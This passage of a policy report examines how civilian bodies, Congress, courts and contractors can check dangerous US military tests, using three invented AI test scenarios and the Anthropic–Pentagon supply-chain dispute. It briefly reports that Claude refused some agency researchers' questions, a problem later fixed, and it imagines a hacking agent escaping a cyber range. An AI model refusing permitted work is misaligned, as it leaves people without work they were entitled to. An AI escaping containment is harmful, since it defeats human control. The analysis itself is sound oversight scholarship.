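A presidential memorandum legally binds the Secretary of Defense, but the President can make an exception to it or withdraw it without asking Congress. A citizen who objects to a test generally cannot enforce such a memorandum in court.

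### What remains of the rule

On 14 December 1977 President Carter issued a successor, Presidential Directive 25 (PD/NSC-25). Its full title, as listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Directives*, covers experiments "with Possible Large-scale Adverse Environmental Effects" and the launch of nuclear systems into space. Congress had by then passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions in advance and gives opponents a basis for lawsuits.

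President Trump changed part of the directive in August 2019. His memorandum, the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), replaced the ninth numbered paragraph with a sentence stating that nuclear launches require "a separate procedure". That wording makes sense only if a general procedure for other experiments still existed. The rest of Carter's directive, with amendments from 1995 and 1996, was therefore still in force then. A later President could have revoked it without much publicity, so a reviewer who wants to rely on it should first ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for the current text.

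The 2019 memorandum sorts nuclear launches into three tiers and expresses exposure in rem, a unit of radiation dose. The average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from all sources.

| Tier | What puts a launch in this tier | Who authorizes a Pentagon launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to a set limit | The Secretary of Defense |
| II | More material than that; a reactor using low-enriched uranium; or at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that gives a member of the public 5 to 25 rem | The Secretary of Defense, after considering an outside review |
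| III | At least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that gives a member of the public more than 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The President |

Before 2019, launches carrying more than a small amount of radioactive material needed White House approval. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* describes the change as a restructuring of how the government regulates and approves nuclear power in space. As a result, the Pentagon now authorizes its own launches in the lower two tiers.

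The outside review for Tiers II and III comes from a board with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission joins when appropriate. The board starts work soon after the mission's conceptual design, so that planners can fix gaps in the safety analysis without delaying the launch. It can recommend more analysis but does not carry out its own, so in this respect it is weaker than Kennedy's science adviser. It reports to the head of the sponsoring agency. After consulting the National Security Adviser, the agency head may restrict members' participation to protect national security.

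The science office also has a smaller role in military launches than in civilian ones. Its director can authorize a civilian Tier III launch or pass the request to the President. The Secretary of Defense sends requests to the President through the National Security Adviser instead, much as Kennedy's paragraph 6 allowed.

Kennedy's rule left agencies to decide what "significant" meant. The tiers have the advantage of giving a test for when a decision must go to the President. However, the sponsor is responsible for preparing the safety analysis that produces the probability, so an optimistic estimate can keep a launch in a lower tier. The type of fuel is harder to dispute. A similar order for AI tests would work better if it relied on facts of this kind, such as whether a hacking agent has any connection to the internet, and not only on the sponsor's estimate of the danger.

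The procedure for launching nuclear systems into space may soon matter more to the Pentagon. In an April memorandum, the White House (2026) announced parallel NASA and Pentagon design competitions for space reactors, with early demonstrations in orbit and on the Moon. If the 2019 tiers still apply, the Secretary of Defense could authorize the launch of a Pentagon reactor that used low-enriched uranium, unless the safety analysis put it in Tier III.

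Neither Kennedy's rule nor Carter's is likely to cover the three invented tests. A stray drone in Test A could kill people in the town without having a large-scale effect on the environment. An escaped hacking agent in Test B would damage computers, which are not part of the "physical or biological environment" in any ordinary sense, though it might also disable part of that environment, such as a city's water supply. Test C affects only what people think and do. A President could require presidential review of such tests in a memorandum as short as Kennedy's.

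### Open-air tests of chemical and biological agents

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died or had to be killed in and around Skull Valley, Utah. Days earlier a jet had sprayed the nerve agent VX during a test at the Army's nearby Dugway Proving Ground. The Army paid the ranchers but did not accept responsibility.

Congress responded the following year with a law that is still in force as section 1512 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It forbids the government to spend money on open-air tests of lethal chemical agents or any biological warfare agents in the United States until the Pentagon has completed a series of steps. The same rule covers moving the agents to or from military bases and disposing of them. Because the law restricts spending, a test that skips the steps is an unlawful use of public funds, even if every officer involved thinks it is safe.

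The Secretary of Defense must first determine that the test is necessary for national security. The Secretary then gives the details to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who "may direct" the Surgeon General (the government's senior public health officer) and other qualified people to review the dangers to public health and recommend precautions. The test cannot proceed until the Pentagon has carried out any precautions they recommend.

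The Surgeon General has no express power to forbid a test but can recommend a precaution that makes it impossible, such as keeping a nerve agent indoors. Only the President, not the Secretary of Defense, can overrule that recommendation, by determining that "overriding considerations of national security" require the test. The Pentagon must then conduct the test in the safest practicable way, and the President must send Congress an explanation as far in advance as practicable.

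This arrangement gives each question to the people best placed to answer it. The Pentagon decides whether it needs the test, health officials decide what would make the test safe, and the President settles any conflict. It also makes an override politically difficult, because the President must personally take responsibility for rejecting medical advice.

The protection has two gaps. First, the word "may" lets the health secretary decline to order a review, which might leave the Pentagon with no precautions to follow. The health secretary might decline to avoid a quarrel with the Secretary of Defense, a fellow cabinet member. Second, Congress gave itself only a right to be consulted. The Pentagon must notify congressional leaders at least 30 days before an open-air test, which gives them time to hold a hearing or draft a law, but they cannot stop the test by objecting. The 30-day minimum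 does not apply when the President has overridden a recommendation.

State governments are entitled to less notice. The Pentagon must tell a governor in advance if it plans to move the agents through the state, but section 1512 does not require it to tell a governor about a test. For example, that section alone would not require the Pentagon to tell Utah's governor before an aircraft sprayed VX there in a test.

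The Secretary of State comes closer to having a full civilian veto over tests abroad than the Surgeon General does. Under section 1513, the Pentagon may not spend money on testing these agents outside the United States if the Secretary determines that the test would violate international law. The section gives the President no power to override that determination. However, the Secretary can block a test only for violating international law, and the President can dismiss the Secretary. Congress also allowed the President to suspend these restrictions during a declared war or national emergency.

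The law would apply to an AI test only because of what the system carried. The sponsor of Test A would have to go through all these steps if the drones sprayed VX, but not if they carried explosives, even if that made them more likely to kill someone in the town. Congress could write a similar law for particular kinds of AI test, but defining them would be harder than listing nerve agents, because whether software is dangerous depends on what it can reach.

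### Jamming tests and the call that stops them

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civil air traffic, has more practical experience of dangerous military tests than any other civilian agency. Some of that experience comes from tests that jam signals from the Global Positioning System (GPS), which many aircraft use to navigate. The armed forces run these tests to find out whether their equipment, including drones, works without GPS. The jamming can affect civil aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, because high-flying aircraft have a clear line of sight to the jammer.

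A sponsor must therefore coordinate the test with the FAA beforehand. The agency works out which routes the jamming might affect, can ask for a different time or lower power, and publishes a warning to pilots. During the test, an air traffic controller, who is a civilian with no connection to the sponsor, can interrupt it within moments by asking for the jamming to stop with the words "stop buzzer" (*buzzer* is an old military code word for jamming).

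This kind of stop authority works well for jamming because the interference ends when the operator switches off the transmitter. But someone must first notice the danger and connect it with the test, and a pilot who trusts a false position may not know there is anything to report. In one confidential safety report to NASA, a controller described a passenger aircraft that lost GPS near a mountain in Idaho in 2018, reportedly because of military jamming. A colleague watching the radar saw that the aircraft had drifted off course and warned the crew.

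In Test A, a controller could have a direct line to the range's safety staff and call them if a drone left the range. The call would help only if the drone still obeyed commands. It would be less useful in Test B, because shutting down the hacking agent would not remove copies it had already placed on other machines.

The FAA also decides where the military may set aside airspace for dangerous activities. Most large test ranges already have such areas, which keep civil aircraft out. If the sponsor of Test A needed a new or larger one, the agency could refuse, which would veto the use of that airspace. However, in a military emergency or an urgent military necessity, federal law allows a military authority to let military aircraft depart from air traffic rules if it decides that this is essential to national defence. The authority must notify the FAA as early as it can and try to consult it,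 but does not need the agency's agreement.

### The El Paso dispute

A dispute in Texas in February 2026 over a laser for shooting down drones tested the FAA's powers. Published accounts do not describe the dispute as involving AI.

Late on 10 February the agency closed the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, and said the closure would last 10 days. It lifted the closure a few hours later. Airlines had to cancel seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had to go elsewhere.

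Reports differ on what caused the closure. Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* on 11 February that the Pentagon had planned to test the laser near the border. The Pentagon and the FAA were due to discuss the plan later that month, but the Pentagon wanted to go ahead, and the FAA closed the airspace. According to an Associated Press account in The Texas Tribune, the Pentagon had instead allowed Customs and Border Protection, the civilian border agency, to use the laser. One source told the reporters that the border agency had fired it near Fort Bliss, an Army base, without coordinating with the FAA.

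According to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), the border agency believed it was shooting down a drug cartel's drone, but the target appears to have been a party balloon. But Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said publicly that the FAA and the military had acted against cartel drones and removed the threat. Local officials doubted this, partly because cartel drones often cross the border and airports do not normally close because of them.

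Reports that the laser was being tested and reports that it was in real use both rely on anonymous officials. Real use is more likely, because separate news organizations heard much the same account and the Associated Press was still reporting it a month later. Both could also be true, if the Pentagon was planning a test and lent the laser to the border agency in the meantime. If the agency was firing at what it thought was an intruder, the rules for tests might not have applied, but a nearby airliner would have been in the same danger.

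On either account, the FAA closed the airspace to the public and did not forbid the laser. Closing airspace protects passengers even when the military refuses to cooperate, but the burden falls on the public. The agency also found it hard to keep the airspace closed. The mayor complained that nobody had warned the city or its hospitals, and members of Congress demanded explanations. A test's sponsor has less reason to make concessions if it expects the agency to reopen a busy airport quickly.

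*Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (Ding, 2026) reports that the military must formally notify the FAA when it takes action against drones in American airspace. This gives the FAA at most a right to be consulted, which is of little use if the notice does not arrive. The two sides already had a poor record of sharing information. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that the FAA and the Army had not shared data on earlier near misses.

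The dispute continued after the closure over El Paso. On 26 February, the military used the laser near the border against a drone it considered threatening. Ding, citing lawmakers, reports that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection. In response, the FAA closed the airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso.

The Pentagon and the FAA then agreed to test the laser together on 7 and 8 March at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The military said the test was meant to "specifically address FAA safety concerns". The FAA got the test without the power to order one, but only after two uses of the laser and two airspace closures. A veto would have let it insist on a test before the laser was first used.

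The same limits would apply to Test A. The FAA could close the airspace over the town to keep airliners away from the drones, but this would not protect people in their homes.

### American civilian bodies for AI

No American civilian body has a comparable power over military AI tests. The one with the most relevant expertise is a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its staff assess new AI models with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that make them. They cannot order a company to withhold a model, and the Pentagon does not need their approval for a test.

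The center would struggle to take on such a role. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the center's parent institute was filling in as of November. The center has also stopped publishing its safety reports, and Congress began asking why in August.

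Its independence is in doubt too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could lead the center to change or tone down its findings. Others hope a closer connection to the President will bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the loss of independence would matter more for a military test, because the center would be advising the President, who also commands the test's sponsor. The center could still help in Test B by assessing whether the hacking agent was likely to break out of the cyber range. A range operator could use the result as a reason to refuse the test.

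On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Part of its job is to reach out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the task force's charter, adds that it will review how companies and agencies report breaches and other incidents. It will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers.

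None of these tasks includes approving military tests. Clayton has called the government "the cop on the beat" in reference to AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His priority is a system for reporting incidents. He cited Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. The government told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. Such reporting helps after a test has gone wrong and might persuade someone to refuse the next one, but it doesn't give anyone the power to do so.

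Clayton also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That principle is clear enough when the company runs the test, but it leaves open who is responsible in Test B if the Pentagon chooses the targets, a contractor runs the cyber range and the company only supplies the model.

The force's membership would be a problem if the President gave it a veto. One of its leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who helps review autonomous weapons and has called for changes to the rules on them. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Pentagon and could sponsor a test like Test B. Trump has also made American leadership in AI a central aim of the force. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A reviewer with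 that priority could still refuse a reckless test, but would have to treat the delay as a danger too.

The administration has so far relied mainly on AI companies to police themselves. In a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026, leading companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to check whether they keep to the agreement. They later agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and convene the committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The committee might notice that a model is unsafe before the military gets it, but has no role in deciding how the military tests the model.

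The quickest way to create a civilian veto would be a presidential order, as in 1963. The force could recommend one without waiting for Congress, since the President can already direct the Pentagon. But a President could withdraw the order as easily as any other, or approve a particular test while it was in force.

### The European Union's military exclusion

European Union regulators have wider legal powers over civilian AI than any American agency, but none over purely military systems. The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Even without this exclusion, the EU would have found it hard to regulate its members' armed forces, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

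The exclusion removes checks that the act applies to civilian tests. A developer that wants to try certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions, outside a laboratory, must submit a plan to a national authority. The authority, which is outside the organization that wants the test, has a veto over the plan and stop authority to suspend or end a test that has begun. Sponsors under Kennedy needed explicit approval, but a developer under the act may treat its plan as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law requires an explicit answer.

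The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same AI system to advertisers and to an army must meet the act's requirements for makers, although the army's military use is exempt. If an army lends a military system to the police or a disaster relief agency, their use of it is not exempt.

In Test C, an EU regulator might have some control over the product that writes the messages but not over a purely military trial of it. The same is true when an American sponsor runs the system from outside the EU and uses its output in Europe only for military purposes. Social media users in Europe could therefore be subjects of a persuasion test that no AI Act regulator could refuse. Each member state can still give a civilian authority a veto over its own armed forces' AI tests, but the act does not require it.

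## Congress, courts and contractors

Congress, the courts and the companies that supply AI do not take orders from the Secretary of Defense. Congress and the courts can also stop a test that the President wants, something no agency under the President can do for long. But all of them usually know less about a test than the people running it, and secrecy can keep them from knowing about it at all.

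| Institution | What it can prevent | How fast | What it knows about secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Any test, by denying it money or writing a ban into law | Usually months | Some members learn of secret programs, but rarely of single tests |
| Courts | A test that probably breaks a law, if somebody entitled to sue does so | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling | Only what the parties can prove, and the government can withhold secrets |
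| Contractors | Use of their own product | At once if they run the system themselves | A lot about the product, sometimes nothing about the test |

### Bans on spending and conditions in law

The government may not spend money that Congress has not provided, so Congress can stop a test by refusing to pay for it. It used this power in the 1980s to stop tests of an Air Force anti-satellite missile, which did not involve AI. At first Congress allowed the Air Force to fire the missile at an object in space only if the President certified, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons. President Reagan signed the certificate in August 1985, and the Air Force destroyed an ageing American research satellite the following month.

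That December Congress banned further tests against objects in orbit for as long as the Soviet Union conducted none. The Air Force kept to the wording of the ban by aiming the missile at stars in two tests in 1986, and it ended the program in 1988. The ban worked where the earlier condition had failed because the President, who wanted the test, could no longer let testing go ahead by certifying it.

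Congress can make a condition harder to meet by requiring more than one official to certify it. The Senate's defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would block spending on certain troop cuts in Europe until 90 days after the regional commander and the Secretary of Defense had each independently sent Congress a certification. A similar rule for Test A, the drone swarm near a town, could require separate certifications from the range commander and the Secretary. The commander would still be the Secretary's subordinate, but would have to put any false assurance in writing.

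Congress cannot give itself a vote on each test. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overturn an executive decision. To stop a test that existing law allows, both chambers have to pass a bill, and if the President vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. Members therefore put most restrictions into the annual defence authorization act, which sets military policy and presidents are reluctant to veto. A sponsor who schedules a test for February may finish it before the next act passes.

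Lawmakers also use smaller penalties. The Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Two sections of the bill limit travel money for Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Such limits may get officials to answer letters sooner, but they don't stop drone flights.

Sometimes Congress delays a test by accident. When it fails to agree on a budget, it passes stopgap funding, which usually forbids new programs. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that the Pentagon will operate on such funding for a whole year. That could delay even a safe test in a new program, while a dangerous test in an existing program went ahead.

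### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has added a reporting duty on autonomous weapons in each of its last three defence acts, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, and to give the reason, the weapon concerned and the waiver's expected duration.

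These duties entitle Congress to be told about decisions, mostly after they are made. They also have the same gaps as the directive, so a prototype flight that needs no senior review needs no waiver, and Congress gets no notice of it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

The fiscal 2026 act orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but it leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues argue that these exclusions may cover the systems with the highest stakes. The hacking agent in Test B would probably be exempt for both reasons.

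Before starting a special access program, the Pentagon's most secret kind of work, federal law requires it to notify the defence committees and wait 30 days. The Secretary can withhold details from most members if sharing them would harm national security, but must still give them to the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. Those few people can cut the program's money in a classified part of the budget, but they cannot hold a public hearing or ask a scientist who lacks clearance whether the Pentagon's safety estimate makes sense. The notice also covers the program as a whole, which may involve hundreds of tests.

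Another law requires notice within 48 hours after certain sensitive cyber operations. Whether the law applies depends largely on where the military intended the effects to occur, so an accidental escape from the cyber range in Test B might not trigger it.

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting, according to Legal 500. Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and can usually issue subpoenas, so the Pentagon will then find it harder to ignore questions about a test. To ban a test, the new majority will still need the President's signature or many Republican votes to override a veto.

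### The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act that would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI by statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that most of these provisions come from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The article also says the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

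The draft would write the existing senior review into law, so the Secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. Early prototype flights would still not need the review.

The draft's effect on waivers is less clear because, as Basumallik and colleagues observe, it does not directly address the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review. Making the review a statutory requirement could end that power. Pentagon lawyers would probably argue that Congress had adopted the directive's process, including the waiver. The negotiators could settle the question by adding one sentence to the draft.

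The draft also sets criteria for designing and testing these weapons. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and must keep a record of how it chose its targets. A range commander could use these criteria to refuse Test A, for example if the swarm had no working way to end an attack. A bill on Coons's website, apparently the one he wrote with Reed, would cover more than weapons. It would sort any AI capability the Pentagon uses by the human judgment needed to protect its personnel and civilians (U.S. Senate, 2026).

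The operational test director would have to ensure that the weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments" and rarely fail. Neither this role nor the director's existing powers cover the safety of people near a test. The office is already short of staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A separate bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from which the committee borrowed, would have the director publish testing standards for AI in autonomous weapons. Outsiders could then at least compare the tests they know about with those standards.

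A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be more useful to people who approve tests. A range commander who learned that the same swarm had ignored a recall order at another range would have a strong reason to refuse the test. The repository can help in this way only if the commander can access it and sponsors report embarrassing results.

The draft bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI that helps to choose nuclear targets. The draft also would not clearly prevent a simulated test of launch software, because a simulation does not launch a weapon. However, the Pentagon would find it harder to justify testing software that it could never lawfully use.

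According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Depending on its exceptions, the ban could restrict Test C, the persuasion experiment on social media, if the model profiled American users to tailor its messages.

The House version is much looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and require that policy to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

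None of this is law yet. In late November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. No provision is settled until there is a final text, so a reviewer should not cite the Senate draft as a ground for refusing a test. The Senate's plan for a robotics and autonomous systems command also looks doubtful. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House committee is resisting the Pentagon's similar project.

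### The Navy sonar case

A court can act much faster than Congress. A federal judge can halt an activity within days by issuing an injunction, an order that forbids it or restricts how it is done. The leading case on injunctions against military exercises is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a Supreme Court decision from November 2008 about sonar training.

The Navy had planned 14 large exercises off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009, using sonar that sends out loud pulses of sound and listens for echoes from quiet submarines. Environmental groups argued that the noise could deafen or injure whales and dolphins, and that the Navy had broken the National Environmental Policy Act by writing a short environmental assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement.

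The trial judge first banned the sonar from the exercises. The appeals court considered that too broad, so in January 2008 she replaced the ban with six limits. The Navy accepted four of them, including a ban on the sonar within 12 miles of the coast, and contested the other two before the Supreme Court. One required ships to switch off the sonar when anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, about 2 kilometres. The other required them to cut its power by about three-quarters when layers of water at different temperatures carried the sound unusually far.

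The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must show four things:

- The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
- The plaintiff is likely to suffer harm that nobody can repair later.
- The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
- The injunction is in the public interest.

The appeals court had required plaintiffs with a strong case to show only a possibility of irreparable harm, which the justices said was too lenient.

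The Navy won on the last two points. The Court held that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm from the sonar, even if that harm would be irreparable. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law. Senior officers had testified that the two limits would interrupt exercises at critical moments and keep crews from practising in conditions where submarines like to hide. The majority gave this testimony great weight, and noted that the Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, pointed to the Navy's own forecast of 564 physical injuries to marine mammals.

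The four accepted limits stayed in place. A lawsuit can therefore make a test safer even when the sponsor wins, provided the sponsor finds some of the limits easy enough to accept.

Opponents of an AI test could try to distinguish the case by arguing that the test is new. The Court remarked that the sonar exercises were not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment", whereas testing an armed swarm or hacking agent might well be. But novelty also makes the plaintiff's task harder, because someone who argues that nobody knows what a swarm will do has trouble proving that it will probably cause harm.

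### Secret environmental reviews

Opponents face a worse problem if the test is secret. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), local groups objected to new Navy bunkers on Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy would not confirm or deny that it planned to store any there. The appeals court tried to work around the secrecy by ordering the Navy to publish a hypothetical impact statement, which would discuss the dangers of nuclear storage without admitting that any was planned.

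The Supreme Court reversed that order. It ruled that environmental law requires agencies to publish only those documents that are available under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified information. If the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons, it had to prepare an impact statement for its own decision-makers, even if the public could not read it. But the groups could not prove that the Navy had such a plan, so no court could check whether it had obeyed the law.

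The Pentagon must still study the environmental effects of a secret AI test when environmental law requires a study, but outsiders may be unable to enforce that duty. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances can ask to see the study. A reviewer inside the Pentagon can also ask, and should not accept secrecy as a reason for not having one.

### What a plaintiff would need to stop an AI test

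A plaintiff must first have standing, which means a concrete injury, existing or imminent, that the test causes and a court can remedy. In Test A, a town resident who knows roughly when and where the drones will fly has a good claim to standing if the resident can show a real chance that the drones will reach the town. In Test B, nobody can say in advance whose computers an escaped agent would damage. The users in Test C may be easier to harm, but they do not know that they are in a test.

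In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who feared secret surveillance could not sue because they had not shown that the surveillance was "certainly impending". People who suspect a secret AI test would face the same objection. Members of Congress usually cannot sue in their place, since the Court has held that losing a vote is not in itself a personal injury to a lawmaker.

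The plaintiff also needs a law that the test breaks. Plaintiffs usually choose the National Environmental Policy Act, but it only requires an agency to study the effects, not to choose the safest option. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how thorough those studies must be. The act suits Test A better than Test C, because the Court decided in 1983 that it did not cover psychological harm caused by the fear of an accident. A clear spending ban would be a stronger ground, because the judge would not have to assess the quality of a study.

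Even a plaintiff with a good claim may not get the evidence, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps material out of court if its release would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from a military test. A bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without looking at the report.

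A court is therefore most likely to stop a test that is public, is close to identifiable people and violates a specific statute. Test A might qualify if the sponsor announced it and skipped a required step, but Tests B and C probably would not.

### The dispute over Claude

AI companies can refuse to supply a product or limit how the buyer uses it. The Pentagon has tried to end such limits. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot forbid a use that the law allows. Few laws forbid particular tests, so the supplier would have few grounds under its contract to object to one.

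Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Talks collapsed early in 2026.

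On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon bar its products from defence contracts. The military nevertheless used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report summarized in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon under the first law, section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Her permanent injunction against the section 3252 designation remains in force.

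On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority read the law as not requiring hostile intent. It found that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure before acting, but held that the mistake made no difference.

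The evidence was weaker than the result might suggest. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was deployed, and that the company had fixed the earlier refusals. The judges asked only whether the Secretary's conclusion was reasonable, and they deferred to him on national security.

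Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

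### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The case for letting suppliers refuse starts with their ordinary freedom to turn down work. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to steer armed drones should not have to help with Test A, any more than an engineer should have to certify a bridge she thinks will fall. The company may also know of faults the sponsor has not found. If the Pentagon can exclude a company from all its contracts for objecting, other companies will learn not to object. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants.

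The case against a company veto begins with accountability. Voters can remove a President and Congress can question a Secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's board. A military that builds its plans around a product cannot safely let the seller decide, operation by operation, which orders to support. Michael made this argument on CNBC on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His list is broader than the two limits at the centre of the failed talks, and he is the company's opponent. If it is accurate, the terms could block much testing as well as use in war.

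The government's argument is weaker for tests than for operations. A model that refuses an order in combat may get soldiers killed, whereas a supplier's withdrawal two months before a test usually just delays the sponsor's work and adds expense. A fair contract could let a supplier withdraw from a test on stated safety grounds up to a set date, while promising uninterrupted service in operations. The Pentagon would then know before signing what it could rely on. The sponsor might object that a delayed test leaves soldiers with an untested weapon, but that justifies setting an early deadline rather than forbidding refusals.

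The dispute concerned use, so its terms do not clearly apply to tests. A promise not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons might or might not cover a trial flight with dummy warheads. A supplier that wants a say over tests needs a contract that covers them and a way to find out about them. If Claude ran on Anthropic's own servers, the company might notice Test B and cut off access within minutes. If the Pentagon ran a copy on a classified network, Anthropic might never learn of the test and could not switch the model off.

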